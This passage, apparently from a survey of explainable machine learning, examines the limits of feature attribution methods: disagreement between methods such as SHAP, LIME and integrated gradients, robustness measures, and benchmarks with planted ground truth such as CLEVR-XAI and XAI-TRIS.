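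A second objection is that a complete score measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input, not how it would respond to further changes. For $3x - 2x^2$, the score of +1 is correct as a measure of that change and wrong only as a prediction of what would happen if $x$ rose further. The theorem is consistent with this objection, and someone who wants to explain why a bank's loss forecast changed between two runs needs exactly this kind of score. But many people use attributions to decide what to change next, and a complete score can still mislead them.

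Some later methods have neither property. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main reason for not making its scores sum to the prediction. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores internal parts of language models, uses only comparisons between scores. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so their sum has no meaning. The theorem doesn't apply to these methods, but that isn't evidence that their scores are right.

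### Three related limits

Bilodeau and colleagues compare their theorem with three other negative results. In one of these, from 2019, Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proved that a complete method can't be "weakly dependent" on the input. For a piecewise linear network, weak dependence means the attribution depends only on the weights. For example, the function $3x$ always has weight 3, but with baseline 0, completeness requires a score of $3x$, which changes with the input.

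In a 2022 study of recourse, Hidde Fokkema and colleagues proved that methods whose scores change continuously with the input can fail near a decision boundary, where the best direction of change switches. The result applies to both Shapley values and integrated gradients. It is narrower than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which applies at any input if the class of models is rich enough.

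In 2022, Tessa Han and colleagues treated attributions as simple approximations of a network within some neighbourhood. They showed that every such method has a neighbourhood where its approximation doesn't match the network. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the mismatch can occur in the neighbourhood the user asks about.

### One ranking for many trained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, consider what happens when someone trains the same kind of model several times. They rank features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their Shapley values across the data. They claim that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, by which they mean correlated. They define the three terms as follows:

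- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance in that model.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of features in some order, without ties.

Caraker and colleagues note that this use of "complete" is unrelated to completeness as a sum. The scores (1/2, 1/2) for $x_1x_2$ have the correct sum but tie the two features, so they don't give a complete ranking.

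The proof also requires what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features in the same correlated group, the first must be more important in one trained model and the second in another. Suppose one credit model relies more on income and another more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, say income above the debt-to-income ratio. A stable ranking then keeps that order for the second model, but a ranking faithful to the second model has to reverse it.

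The argument is valid, but its premise already contains nearly all of its conclusion, because one fixed order can't match two opposite orders, whatever caused them. The result is also not a fault in any attribution method. If two networks use the features differently, their correct rankings should differ, and a method that gave both the same ranking would misdescribe at least one of them. Caraker and colleagues agree that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model.

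Correlation between features matters only as a reason to expect the Rashomon property. If two features play exactly the same role in the data, swapping them in a trained model gives another model that predicts equally well, with their importances swapped. This argument is sound but requires exact symmetry. If income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated but one predicts default better, every accurate model might still rank them in the same order.

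The step from possible models to those that training produces is weaker. It assumes that two correlated features almost never have exactly equal importance, and Caraker and colleagues describe their argument for this as informal. The assumption conflicts with their idealised model of boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, because any given pair in a group of three correlated features ties one third of the time in that model. For neural networks, they claim the result only if training makes one feature in each group dominant. They report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets, which suggests that the problem is common in practice, but not that correlation makes it unavoidable.

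Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies each logical step. They count 305 theorems and lemmas, 80 of them with multi-step proofs. The checking exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. Lean confirms that the main theorem's conclusion follows from the Rashomon property, but not that any class of trained networks has this property.

For boosted trees, they assume a formula for how often the trees use each feature and derive that the dominant feature in a group is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the others, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This ratio is 5.26 at a correlation of 0.9, but in their own experiments, trees of four different depths used the dominant feature only 1.30 to 2.49 times as often as the others. Although the derivation passed the check, the assumed formula describes real trees poorly.

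Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their feature importances to get a stable ranking. Features with the same role in the data then get roughly equal scores. These averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce, but a lender explaining a particular refusal uses only one of those models. If that model relies on income and ignores the debt-to-income ratio, a lender who uses the averaged scores will give the applicant a false reason.

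## How far the methods agree on the same predictions

Running several methods on the same prediction is an easy check because it doesn't require knowing the correct scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem.

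### Measures of agreement

Nearly all the interviewees said that scores from different methods can't be compared directly, because a regression coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They instead compared the five to ten top-ranked features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
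| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that both attributions have in common |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both put in the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both include with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both put in the same position with the same sign |
| Rank correlation | How closely the two rankings match over a chosen set of features |
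| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both put in the same order |

Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and the other measures run from 0 to 1. For $n$ features without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$.

Suppose two methods rank ten features, A to J. The first ranks them alphabetically. The second puts C and D ahead of A and B and leaves the other six where they were. Four features move two places each, so the squared differences sum to 16 and $\rho = 1 - 96/990 = 0.90$. But the top two features are A and B in one ranking and C and D in the other, so feature agreement is 0 at $k=2$. It rises to 2/3 at $k=3$ and to 1 at $k=4$. A lender that gives rejected applicants two reasons would give entirely different ones depending on the method,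 despite the high correlation.

Two methods can also agree on the top features while their full rankings are nearly uncorrelated. If the second method keeps A and B on top but reverses the order of the other eight, feature agreement at $k=2$ is 1 and the rank correlation is −0.02. For this reason, *MCIR* (2026) uses separate measures for the top features and the whole ranking.

Sign agreement matters because people normally pick the top features by the absolute value of their scores. An attribution and its negative have the same top features in the same order, but their sign agreement is 0. One interviewee recalled two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

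### What Krishna and colleagues measured

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets and, by their count, eight predictive models. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The data sets were COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants, seven features each), records of 1,000 German loan applicants (20 features each), news articles, and photographs.

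For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so any two sets must share at least three. Two random sets of five share 71 percent of their features on average.

The methods disagreed more on the German loan data. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this may be because the data has more features, and so more possible rankings. Two random rankings put a given feature in the same position one time in seven when there are seven features, but one time in 20 when there are 20.

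Agreement was even lower for news articles. On the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict measure, since moving the first word to eleventh place shifts all the others and lowers the score to 0, even though the 11 words are the same. But the methods also chose different words. The gradient and gradient times input, one of the better pairs, had a feature agreement of 0.61.

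For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions of neighbouring pixels, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features explains the difference, but the methods differ as well. SmoothGrad measures slopes, whereas integrated gradients measures contributions to a change in output.

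### How people chose between conflicting explanations

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. The participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 percent of cases. The figure doesn't estimate how often explanations disagree in general, because the team had picked the pairs to cover different levels of agreement.

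When participants saw methods disagree, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time it was an option, and gradient times input only 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. A further 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. A match with intuition shows that an explanation is plausible, but none of these reasons shows that it is faithful to the network.

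Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, which is 12 of the 14 people.

### Correct answers to different questions

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found similar disagreement on the COMPAS data but argue that it arises mainly because the methods measure different effects. One of their examples uses the formula

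$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise},$$

where $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2. Consider a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and suppose that a network has learned the formula exactly.

| What the method measures | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution compared with zero | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution compared with the average | 1 | 0 |

The two features tie in the first row, $x_2$ leads in the second, and $x_1$ leads in the third. All six scores are correct.

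Koenen and Wright simulated data with 12 independent features and additive effects to test how data preparation affects the scores. They trained 200 networks for each setting and measured the correlation between each feature's scores and its true effects across 1,000 test cases.

Most methods correlated highly with the true effects when numeric features were standardised to have an average of 0. Without this step, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable, especially for nonlinear effects. Using the average as the baseline largely fixed the problem.

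The encoding of categories mattered too. Label encoding replaces categories with integers, which gives them an order they don't have and makes zero a poor baseline. One-hot encoding worked better with most methods. It gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, and Koenen and Wright added up the scores of these columns to get one score per feature.

Slope-based methods did badly in all these tests, sometimes with negative correlations. But the gradient was almost perfect at picking the 10 relevant features out of 20 for linear effects and for categories. It identified which features mattered without measuring how much each contributed.

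Koenen and Wright say that their results contradict the disagreement problem, but their correlations follow one feature across many cases, whereas Krishna and colleagues compared the features within one case. Subtracting 2 from every score of $x_2$ leaves its correlation across cases unchanged but reverses the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that such shifts lead to disagreement once people rank the scores.

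Their simulations also leave out interactions and correlated features. *GRANITE* (2026) treats these as the main sources of disagreement and divides the data into regions where they have less influence, so that the methods agree better within each region. The argument that baselines are the main cause of disagreement is therefore well supported for additive effects, but it is untested for the networks where other causes are most likely.

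### Two methods with the same baseline

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared integrated gradients with baseline Shapley, which computes Shapley values from a single baseline. They used the same baseline for both methods. The two methods give identical scores for any differentiable function that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and for products of different features. On additive data like Koenen and Wright's, they would therefore agree if the network had learned the effects exactly.

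The scores can differ when a feature in a product is squared, as in the earlier $x_1^2x_2$ example. For a term $\beta x_1x_2^2$ and baseline $r$, subtracting the formulas of Feng and colleagues gives

$$\phi_1^{\text{Shapley}} - \phi_1^{\text{IG}} = \frac{\beta\,(x_1 - r_1)(x_2 - r_2)^2}{6}.$$

Halving both features' distances from the baseline reduces this gap to an eighth.

One of their test functions includes the terms $x_3 + x_4 + 0.5x_3x_4^2$, with features between −1 and 2 and a baseline of 0.5. The two methods' scores differ most when both features are 2. Baseline Shapley then gives $x_3$ and $x_4$ scores of 3.09 and 3.84, and integrated gradients gives them 2.81 and 4.13, so both methods rank $x_4$ first.

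Feng and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated rows and compared the methods on 100 random inputs. For an additive function, the methods should have agreed exactly, but small gaps appeared because the trained networks didn't reproduce the function perfectly. For a function with interactions, the gaps between methods were not much larger for the trained networks than for the function itself.

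They conclude that users can choose whichever method is more convenient, and they favour baseline Shapley because it also works for decision trees. This seems reasonable for small tables. But their functions had at most eight features, and they judged the differences between the methods from histograms without checking whether any rankings changed. The results could be different for an image network with thousands of input pixels and a black baseline far from the input.

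### Aligning the methods before comparing them

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the way a method perturbs inputs, and the rule by which some methods pass scores back through the layers. Only some of these choices change the question. A fair comparison should therefore align the following before counting any difference as disagreement:

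- **The network.** Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 data sets that models with identical predictions can have very different attributions, especially when one is linear and the other uses trees. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), feature rankings from similarly accurate models of street scenes had an average agreement of 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1.
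- **The output.** Both methods should explain the same class on the same scale, since a score for a probability is not comparable with one for log odds.
- **The features.** If one method scores pixels and the other scores regions, the pixel scores need adding up by region.
- **The reference.** This includes the choice between marginal and conditional references.
- **The quantity.** A slope is not a contribution. Multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline gives an estimate of one.

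For the COMPAS network, Krishna and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on all 128 coalitions, so sampling error does not explain KernelSHAP's disagreement with the other methods there.

After these steps, the methods differ only in how they divide the same change in output. Much of the disagreement among gradient-based methods in the COMPAS results would probably disappear. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which both estimate contributions. The pairs that consistently disagreed each combined a method that measures slopes with one that estimates contributions.

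Attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction. For $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, formulas in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) give scores of (2, 2) for gradient times input and (4/3, 2/3) for integrated gradients. The output changes by 2, but the gradient times input scores add up to 4, so that method is wrong here, at least for anyone who wants to divide up the change. The same check can't settle a disagreement between integrated gradients and baseline Shapley, because both methods' scores add up to the correct total.

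### Agreement with itself when the input changes slightly

Researchers also test whether a method gives similar scores to similar inputs, a property they call robustness. One common measure, sensitivity, is the largest distance between the attribution for an input and the attributions for nearby training examples that the network puts in the same class.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that such measures often penalise a method for the network's own instability. The network may treat two images differently even if they look alike to a person, and a faithful attribution should then differ too. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the noisy images when random noise of up to 0.05 was added to the pixels, and 85 percent when the noise was up to 0.06.

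Their alternative counts two inputs as similar only if the network's scores for the predicted class are also close:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Here $F_y$ is the score for the predicted class. The experimenter sets the limits $\delta$ and $\rho$, trains a separate image generator for each explained image to produce such inputs, and then averages the distances between the attributions.

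Kiourti and colleagues compared an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three image collections. On small colour photographs, integrated gradients ranked last by sensitivity for the accurate network but fourth for the inaccurate one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. The researchers take this as a sign that the measure assesses the methods rather than the networks.

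The criticism of the older measures is convincing, but a constant order doesn't show that the new measure is right. The new measure depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score would halve a method's distance. A network can also produce equal outputs using different features. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are close together and both give an output of 1.01. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the first input scores of (1.01, 0) and the second (0, 1.01). The new measure would count this difference as poor robustness, although the scores correctly reflect which feature determines the output.

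Baseline Shapley barely changes in this example, from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51). That could be a good reason to prefer it if tiny measurement errors should not change an explanation. But robustness alone is not evidence of faithfulness, since a method that produced the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly robust. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but scored lowest on a feature-removal test, while integrated gradients was less robust but scored higher.

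### What agreement can show

If several methods agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the choices in which they differ, but it may still depend on the choices they share. For example, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both give a score of 0 to any feature that equals its baseline value, so their agreement on that score doesn't show that the network ignores the feature.

Changing the network can also increase agreement. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict well and to make the gradient agree with integrated gradients. On housing data, the rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 percent. It also rose from 56 to 79 percent between SmoothGrad and LIME, a pair the training had not targeted. The networks lost some accuracy but still did better than linear models.

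Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the training may make networks behave more like linear functions, on which many methods agree. That could be useful to a bank that wants its explanations to depend less on the choice of method. However, the training doesn't change the methods' formulas, so the increase in agreement is no reason to trust them more on a network trained without it.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret when the explanations are of different kinds. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies language models' explanations of their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. It compares the features a model lists as important with the changes it predicts would reverse its decision. The overlap was low for ChatGPT-5, lower still for Llama-3.1, and higher for Claude-4.6. Low overlap alone doesn't show that either explanation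 is false. If a match requires both the name and the address to agree, for example, changing either one reverses the decision, while an attribution may credit both. These explanations are also text the models generated, not scores computed from their weights.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores with the measured effects of changing signals inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They scored each signal by its contribution to a probe, a small classifier they had trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews. With a nonlinear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects.

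With a linear probe, the three methods gave identical scores, as they must mathematically. These scores had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the direction of the measured effects, while the probe's plain weights had a correlation of 0.41. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness. But the comparison doesn't prove the scores wrong, because the scores explained the probe's output, while the experiment measured how strongly GPT-2 itself preferred the word "wonderful" to "awful".

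## Tests on data with known relevant features

Agreement between two methods can't show that either is right, so researchers also make data in which they decide which features matter. The test usually has four steps:

1. Choose the relevant features and a rule that links them to the label, and fill the rest of the input with values that carry no information about the label.
2. Train a network on these data and check its accuracy on new examples.
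3. Compute attributions for the new examples. Several studies keep only those the network classifies correctly, because a wrong prediction may rest on other features.
4. Measure how much of each attribution falls on the planted features.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, define two measures for the last step. Mass accuracy is the planted features' share of the total score. Rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring features as there are planted ones and gives the share of them that are planted. If $P$ is the set of planted features, $T$ is the set of the $|P|$ features with the highest scores, and every score $s_i$ is non-negative,

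$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|P|}$$

Suppose an input has ten features, two of them planted. The planted features score 5 and 1, two others score 3 and 1, and the rest score 0. The planted features receive 6 of the 10 total points, so mass accuracy is 0.6. The two highest scores are 5 and 3, and only the first belongs to a planted feature, so rank accuracy is 0.5. Random scores would average 0.2 on both measures, because two of the ten features are planted.

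Attributions often contain negative scores, which an experimenter has to convert before computing mass accuracy, for example by taking absolute values or squares. Squaring the scores in this example raises mass accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72, because it gives the largest score more weight. Mass accuracies from two studies are therefore comparable only if both converted the scores the same way.

### Questions about synthetic scenes

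Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark with 10,000 computer-generated pictures of coloured objects on a plain grey surface. Each picture comes with questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The question determines which object is relevant, so the correct heatmap for a picture depends on the question.

There are 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that involve tasks such as counting or comparing. The second group has no unique ground truth for which pixels are relevant. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the relevant pixels could be only the cube's or could also include those of the objects to its left. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks, or maps of relevant pixels, for each of these questions.

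They trained a network that answered 98.2 percent of the single-object questions correctly and tested ten attribution methods on it. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest mass accuracy on these questions, at 0.85. Integrated gradients reached 0.71, SmoothGrad 0.60, guided backpropagation 0.58, the gradient 0.49 and gradient times input 0.43. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, was one of the two worst.

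This ranking is mainly of historical interest because it comes from one network and the researchers tuned each method's settings on the benchmark itself, which requires knowing the relevant pixels. The effect of the baseline is more informative. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with a baseline in the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 with a black one. Every grey background pixel differs from black, so it can receive credit even though it carries no information.

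When Arras and colleagues restricted the test to questions about an object's colour, which can be answered only from the object itself, the accuracy of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. They conclude that the network focuses on the target object for other questions too. But the network also has to find that object, and it may use the other objects to rule them out. Integrated gradients placed more than 90 percent of its attribution on objects, so most of the attribution that missed the target fell on other objects. Some of this apparent error could accurately reflect the network's use of those objects.

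### When the network can ignore the planted feature

The main objection to planted data is that a network doesn't have to use the planted feature. Each picture in Shah and colleagues' data contained a vehicle that predicted the class perfectly, but their networks didn't use it. A benchmark that counted the vehicle as relevant would penalise an attribution for correctly leaving it out.

In 2019, Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim introduced BAM, a benchmark of photographs with objects pasted onto scenes. One network is trained to name the object and another to name the scene, so the object should matter more to the first. In BAM, a pasted object that is correlated with the scene is also expected to receive a high attribution score for the scene network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) object to this expectation in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, because the scene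 alone is enough to predict the label and the network may use only that.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2020 data set by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the background always matched the label "dog" or "bird". Networks trained on it did well on the background alone, so Adebayo and colleagues took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues showed that a network could also do well on the animal alone. High accuracy on one part of an image shows that this part is sufficient, but the network may still use the rest.

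One test design ensures that a network can predict the labels well only by using a known feature. Researchers start with photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. No network can then predict the new labels from the original photographs with an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. The researchers then alter the images according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to one class. At $r = 0.5$, the bird is useless for predicting the label, and only the watermark can help the network do better than chance. A network that ignored the watermark would almost never reach 95 percent accuracy on 200 test images by luck.

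A missing watermark is also informative, because the network can use an empty corner to predict the other class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as relevant every pixel that any of the alterations could have changed, including in images without the watermark.

Researchers trained 100 networks on images of pairs of similar species with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. In the 70 percent of runs that exceeded 95 percent accuracy, nearly all of an attribution's mass should have fallen on the altered region. When that region covered 40 percent of the image, SHAP, the best of the five methods, placed only 69 percent of the mass there on average, compared with the 40 percent expected from random scores. Methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, and SHAP did better on larger watermarks than on small ones, which a person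 is more likely to miss.

At higher values of $r$, the bird becomes useful again and the correct share is less clear. Zhou and colleagues calculated it by dividing the network's accuracy between the bird and the watermark with Shapley values. A network with perfect accuracy gains 0.5 over guessing. The watermark adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least $1 - r$ if it comes second, so its share is at least

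$$\frac{\tfrac12\bigl[0.5 + (1-r)\bigr]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

At $r = 0.8$ this is 70 percent. Most methods didn't follow the predicted trend, but this is weaker evidence against them than the result at $r = 0.5$, because the formula divides accuracy over a whole data set, whereas the methods explain single predictions.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights on beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network exceeded 97 percent accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6 percent of the attention, little more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. One likely reason is that this network mixes information between neighbouring words before it computes attention. When it gives "beer" a high weight, it may therefore be using information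 about the preceding "the".

Before a method is used on a real network, the researchers recommend testing it on a similar network that has to use a known feature. Failure to find that feature is a good reason to distrust the method, but success is weaker evidence in its favor, since an ordinary network may combine its features in ways that the test didn't include.

### Features that only remove noise

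Even when the planted feature is the only one that predicts the label, the network may have good reason to use others. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues have studied suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the target on their own but help a model remove noise from another feature. The simplest example has a target $y$, independent noise $n$, and two features:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

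The ideal model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. Without $x_2$, no model can remove all the noise from $x_1$. If $y$ and $n$ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, with an average squared error of 1/2.

Suppose a model recovers $y$ by computing $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$ is noise. When $y = n = 1$, the input is (2, 1) and the output is 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the attribution (2, −1). If $n$ is 100 instead, the attribution becomes (101, −100), although $y$ is still 1. Wilming and colleagues showed in 2023 that many popular methods can assign arbitrarily high importance to a suppressor in a two-feature linear example.

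The score of −1 for $x_2$ is a false positive by data ground truth, because the feature is independent of $y$. A researcher who took it for a sign of disease would be wrong. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) adopt this standard in *XAI-TRIS*, counting a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target or the designers built one in.

The score is correct by model ground truth. Raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and an engineer who needs to know what happens if the sensor for $x_2$ fails would miss this if the score were 0. The two verdicts are compatible. A score of −1 does not imply that $x_2$ predicts $y$ or that the method has misdescribed the model.

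Changing the reference doesn't remove the conflict. With the normal distributions above and a conditional reference, the Shapley values are (1, 0) at (2, 1), but (1/4, −1/4) at (1, 1), where $y = 0$ and $n = 1$. The suppressor scores 0 at (2, 1) only because its contributions happen to cancel there.

### Suppressors in images

XAI-TRIS tests whether similar problems occur in images. Clark and colleagues generated images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, with 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. There are four tasks:

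- In the linear task, the image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions but multiplies the background by the pattern.
- In the third task, the network has to recognise a T or an L in any position, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the last task, both shapes always appear, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

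The backgrounds are random noise, smoothed noise, or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape indicates the noise underneath the shape. A network can use that pixel as a suppressor.

The researchers trained a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network and tested 16 attribution methods. Besides mass accuracy, they calculated how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the planted pixels. They divided this distance by the largest possible one and subtracted the result from 1. This measure penalizes scores close to the planted pixels less than scores far from them.

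Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on random noise, and no method was best in every test. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods in the last two tasks. The detector never uses the network, so a benchmark it can score well on rewards heatmaps for tracing shapes. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the task with moving shapes, because those shapes stood out far more than objects in real images usually do.

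The decline on smoothed backgrounds has been attributed to suppressors. This is plausible, but overlap with the planted shapes could fall for either of two reasons. The methods may have highlighted pixels that the network ignored, or the network may have used nearby pixels to subtract noise and the methods may have correctly highlighted those pixels.

The benchmark also doesn't show which planted pixels the network uses. In the linear task, a network could use only the top-left pixels and predict an L whenever the T is missing. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that using only some of the planted pixels is equally correct. Mass accuracy doesn't fall when an attribution leaves out a planted pixel, but rank accuracy does.

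Suppressors also weaken the guarantee that Zhou and colleagues offer. A network may detect that part of a photograph is unusually bright by comparing it with the rest, in which case pixels outside the altered region affect the output even though they don't predict the label. A watermark is safer because the network can detect it without that comparison.

### Benchmarks with a score for every feature

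Planted features show where the scores should fall but not how large each should be. A known function can supply the sizes too. In 2021, Mamalakis and colleagues published a geoscience benchmark in which the target is a sum of separate functions, one for each location on a map of sea surface temperatures:

$$y = \sum_i C_i(x_i)$$

When a function sums a term $C_i(x_i)$ for each location $i$, that location contributes $C_i(x_i) - C_i(r_i)$ relative to a baseline $r$. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley agree on such a function. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to learn one and compared the network's attributions with the known contributions. These contributions are correct for the function but may not be for the network. Because temperatures at neighbouring locations are correlated, a network could rely too much on one location and too little on another and still predict well.

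When features interact, the sizes also depend on the attribution formula, as they did in Higgs and colleagues' comparison with the Lorenz equations.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) derives a reference attribution for every example in three artificial tables, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. At most six features appear in the formulas, and the rest are noise. For each example, Katakam multiplies the slope of the true formula for the correct class by each feature's distance from its average, and treats the absolute values of the results as the correct attribution.

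The study also proposes a new method, AGOP-IxG. It multiplies the network's gradient $g$ at the input by a matrix $M_K$, which records how gradients vary together over the training data, leaving out the weakest directions of variation. The score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = (x_j - \bar x_j)\,(gM_K)_j$$

A feature can therefore get a score even if its own gradient is zero at this input. The table shows the average rank correlation with the derived scores, followed by the share of the attribution that went to noise features.

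| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 7% | 0.52 / 24% | 0.53 / 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 16% | 0.51 / 41% | 0.47 / 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 / 17% | 0.36 / 62% | 0.23 / 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 25% | 0.40 / 45% | 0.43 / 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 / 30% | 0.40 / 46% | 0.43 / 54% |

The new method leads on both measures in all three tasks, but there are several reasons not to read the table as a ranking of faithfulness. One is that the derived scores use the same kind of formula as AGOP-IxG. For one class formula, $x_2x_3 + x_4$, at an input where all three features equal 1 and their averages are 0, the derived attribution gives each feature 1/3. Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give 1/4 each to $x_2$ and $x_3$ and 1/2 to $x_4$. The benchmark would count those values as errors even if the network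 had learned the formula exactly.

The labels also don't determine the formulas. Adding the same function of the input to all three class scores changes none of the labels, but it can change the slopes and so the attributions derived from them. A network may therefore learn the task perfectly and still have correct attributions that differ from those derived from the formulas.

Some of the 41 percent that SHAP assigned to noise features in the sparse task could be correct. In the two nonlinear tasks, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on their training data but only about 85 percent on new data, a gap Katakam attributes to noise in the labels. To fit those labels, the networks had to learn something besides the true formulas, and they may have used the noise features to do it. If so, a method that filters out weak gradient directions might be hiding the networks' use of those features.

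### Outlines drawn by people

Ordinary photographs contain no planted features, so researchers often use outlines that people have drawn around the object or the diseased area. A localisation test measures how well a heatmap overlaps such an outline. This is a weaker standard than planted data, because the rest of the image may also contain information that the model can use.

Arras and colleagues cite image classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and reported a herd of sheep on a green hillside with no sheep. If 90 percent of a network's output for "cow" comes from the grass, a faithful heatmap puts 90 percent of its mass outside the cow's outline and has a mass accuracy of 0.1. A heatmap that highlights only the cow scores 1.0. The test therefore favours the false explanation when the network relies on the background, which is when a user most needs a faithful one.

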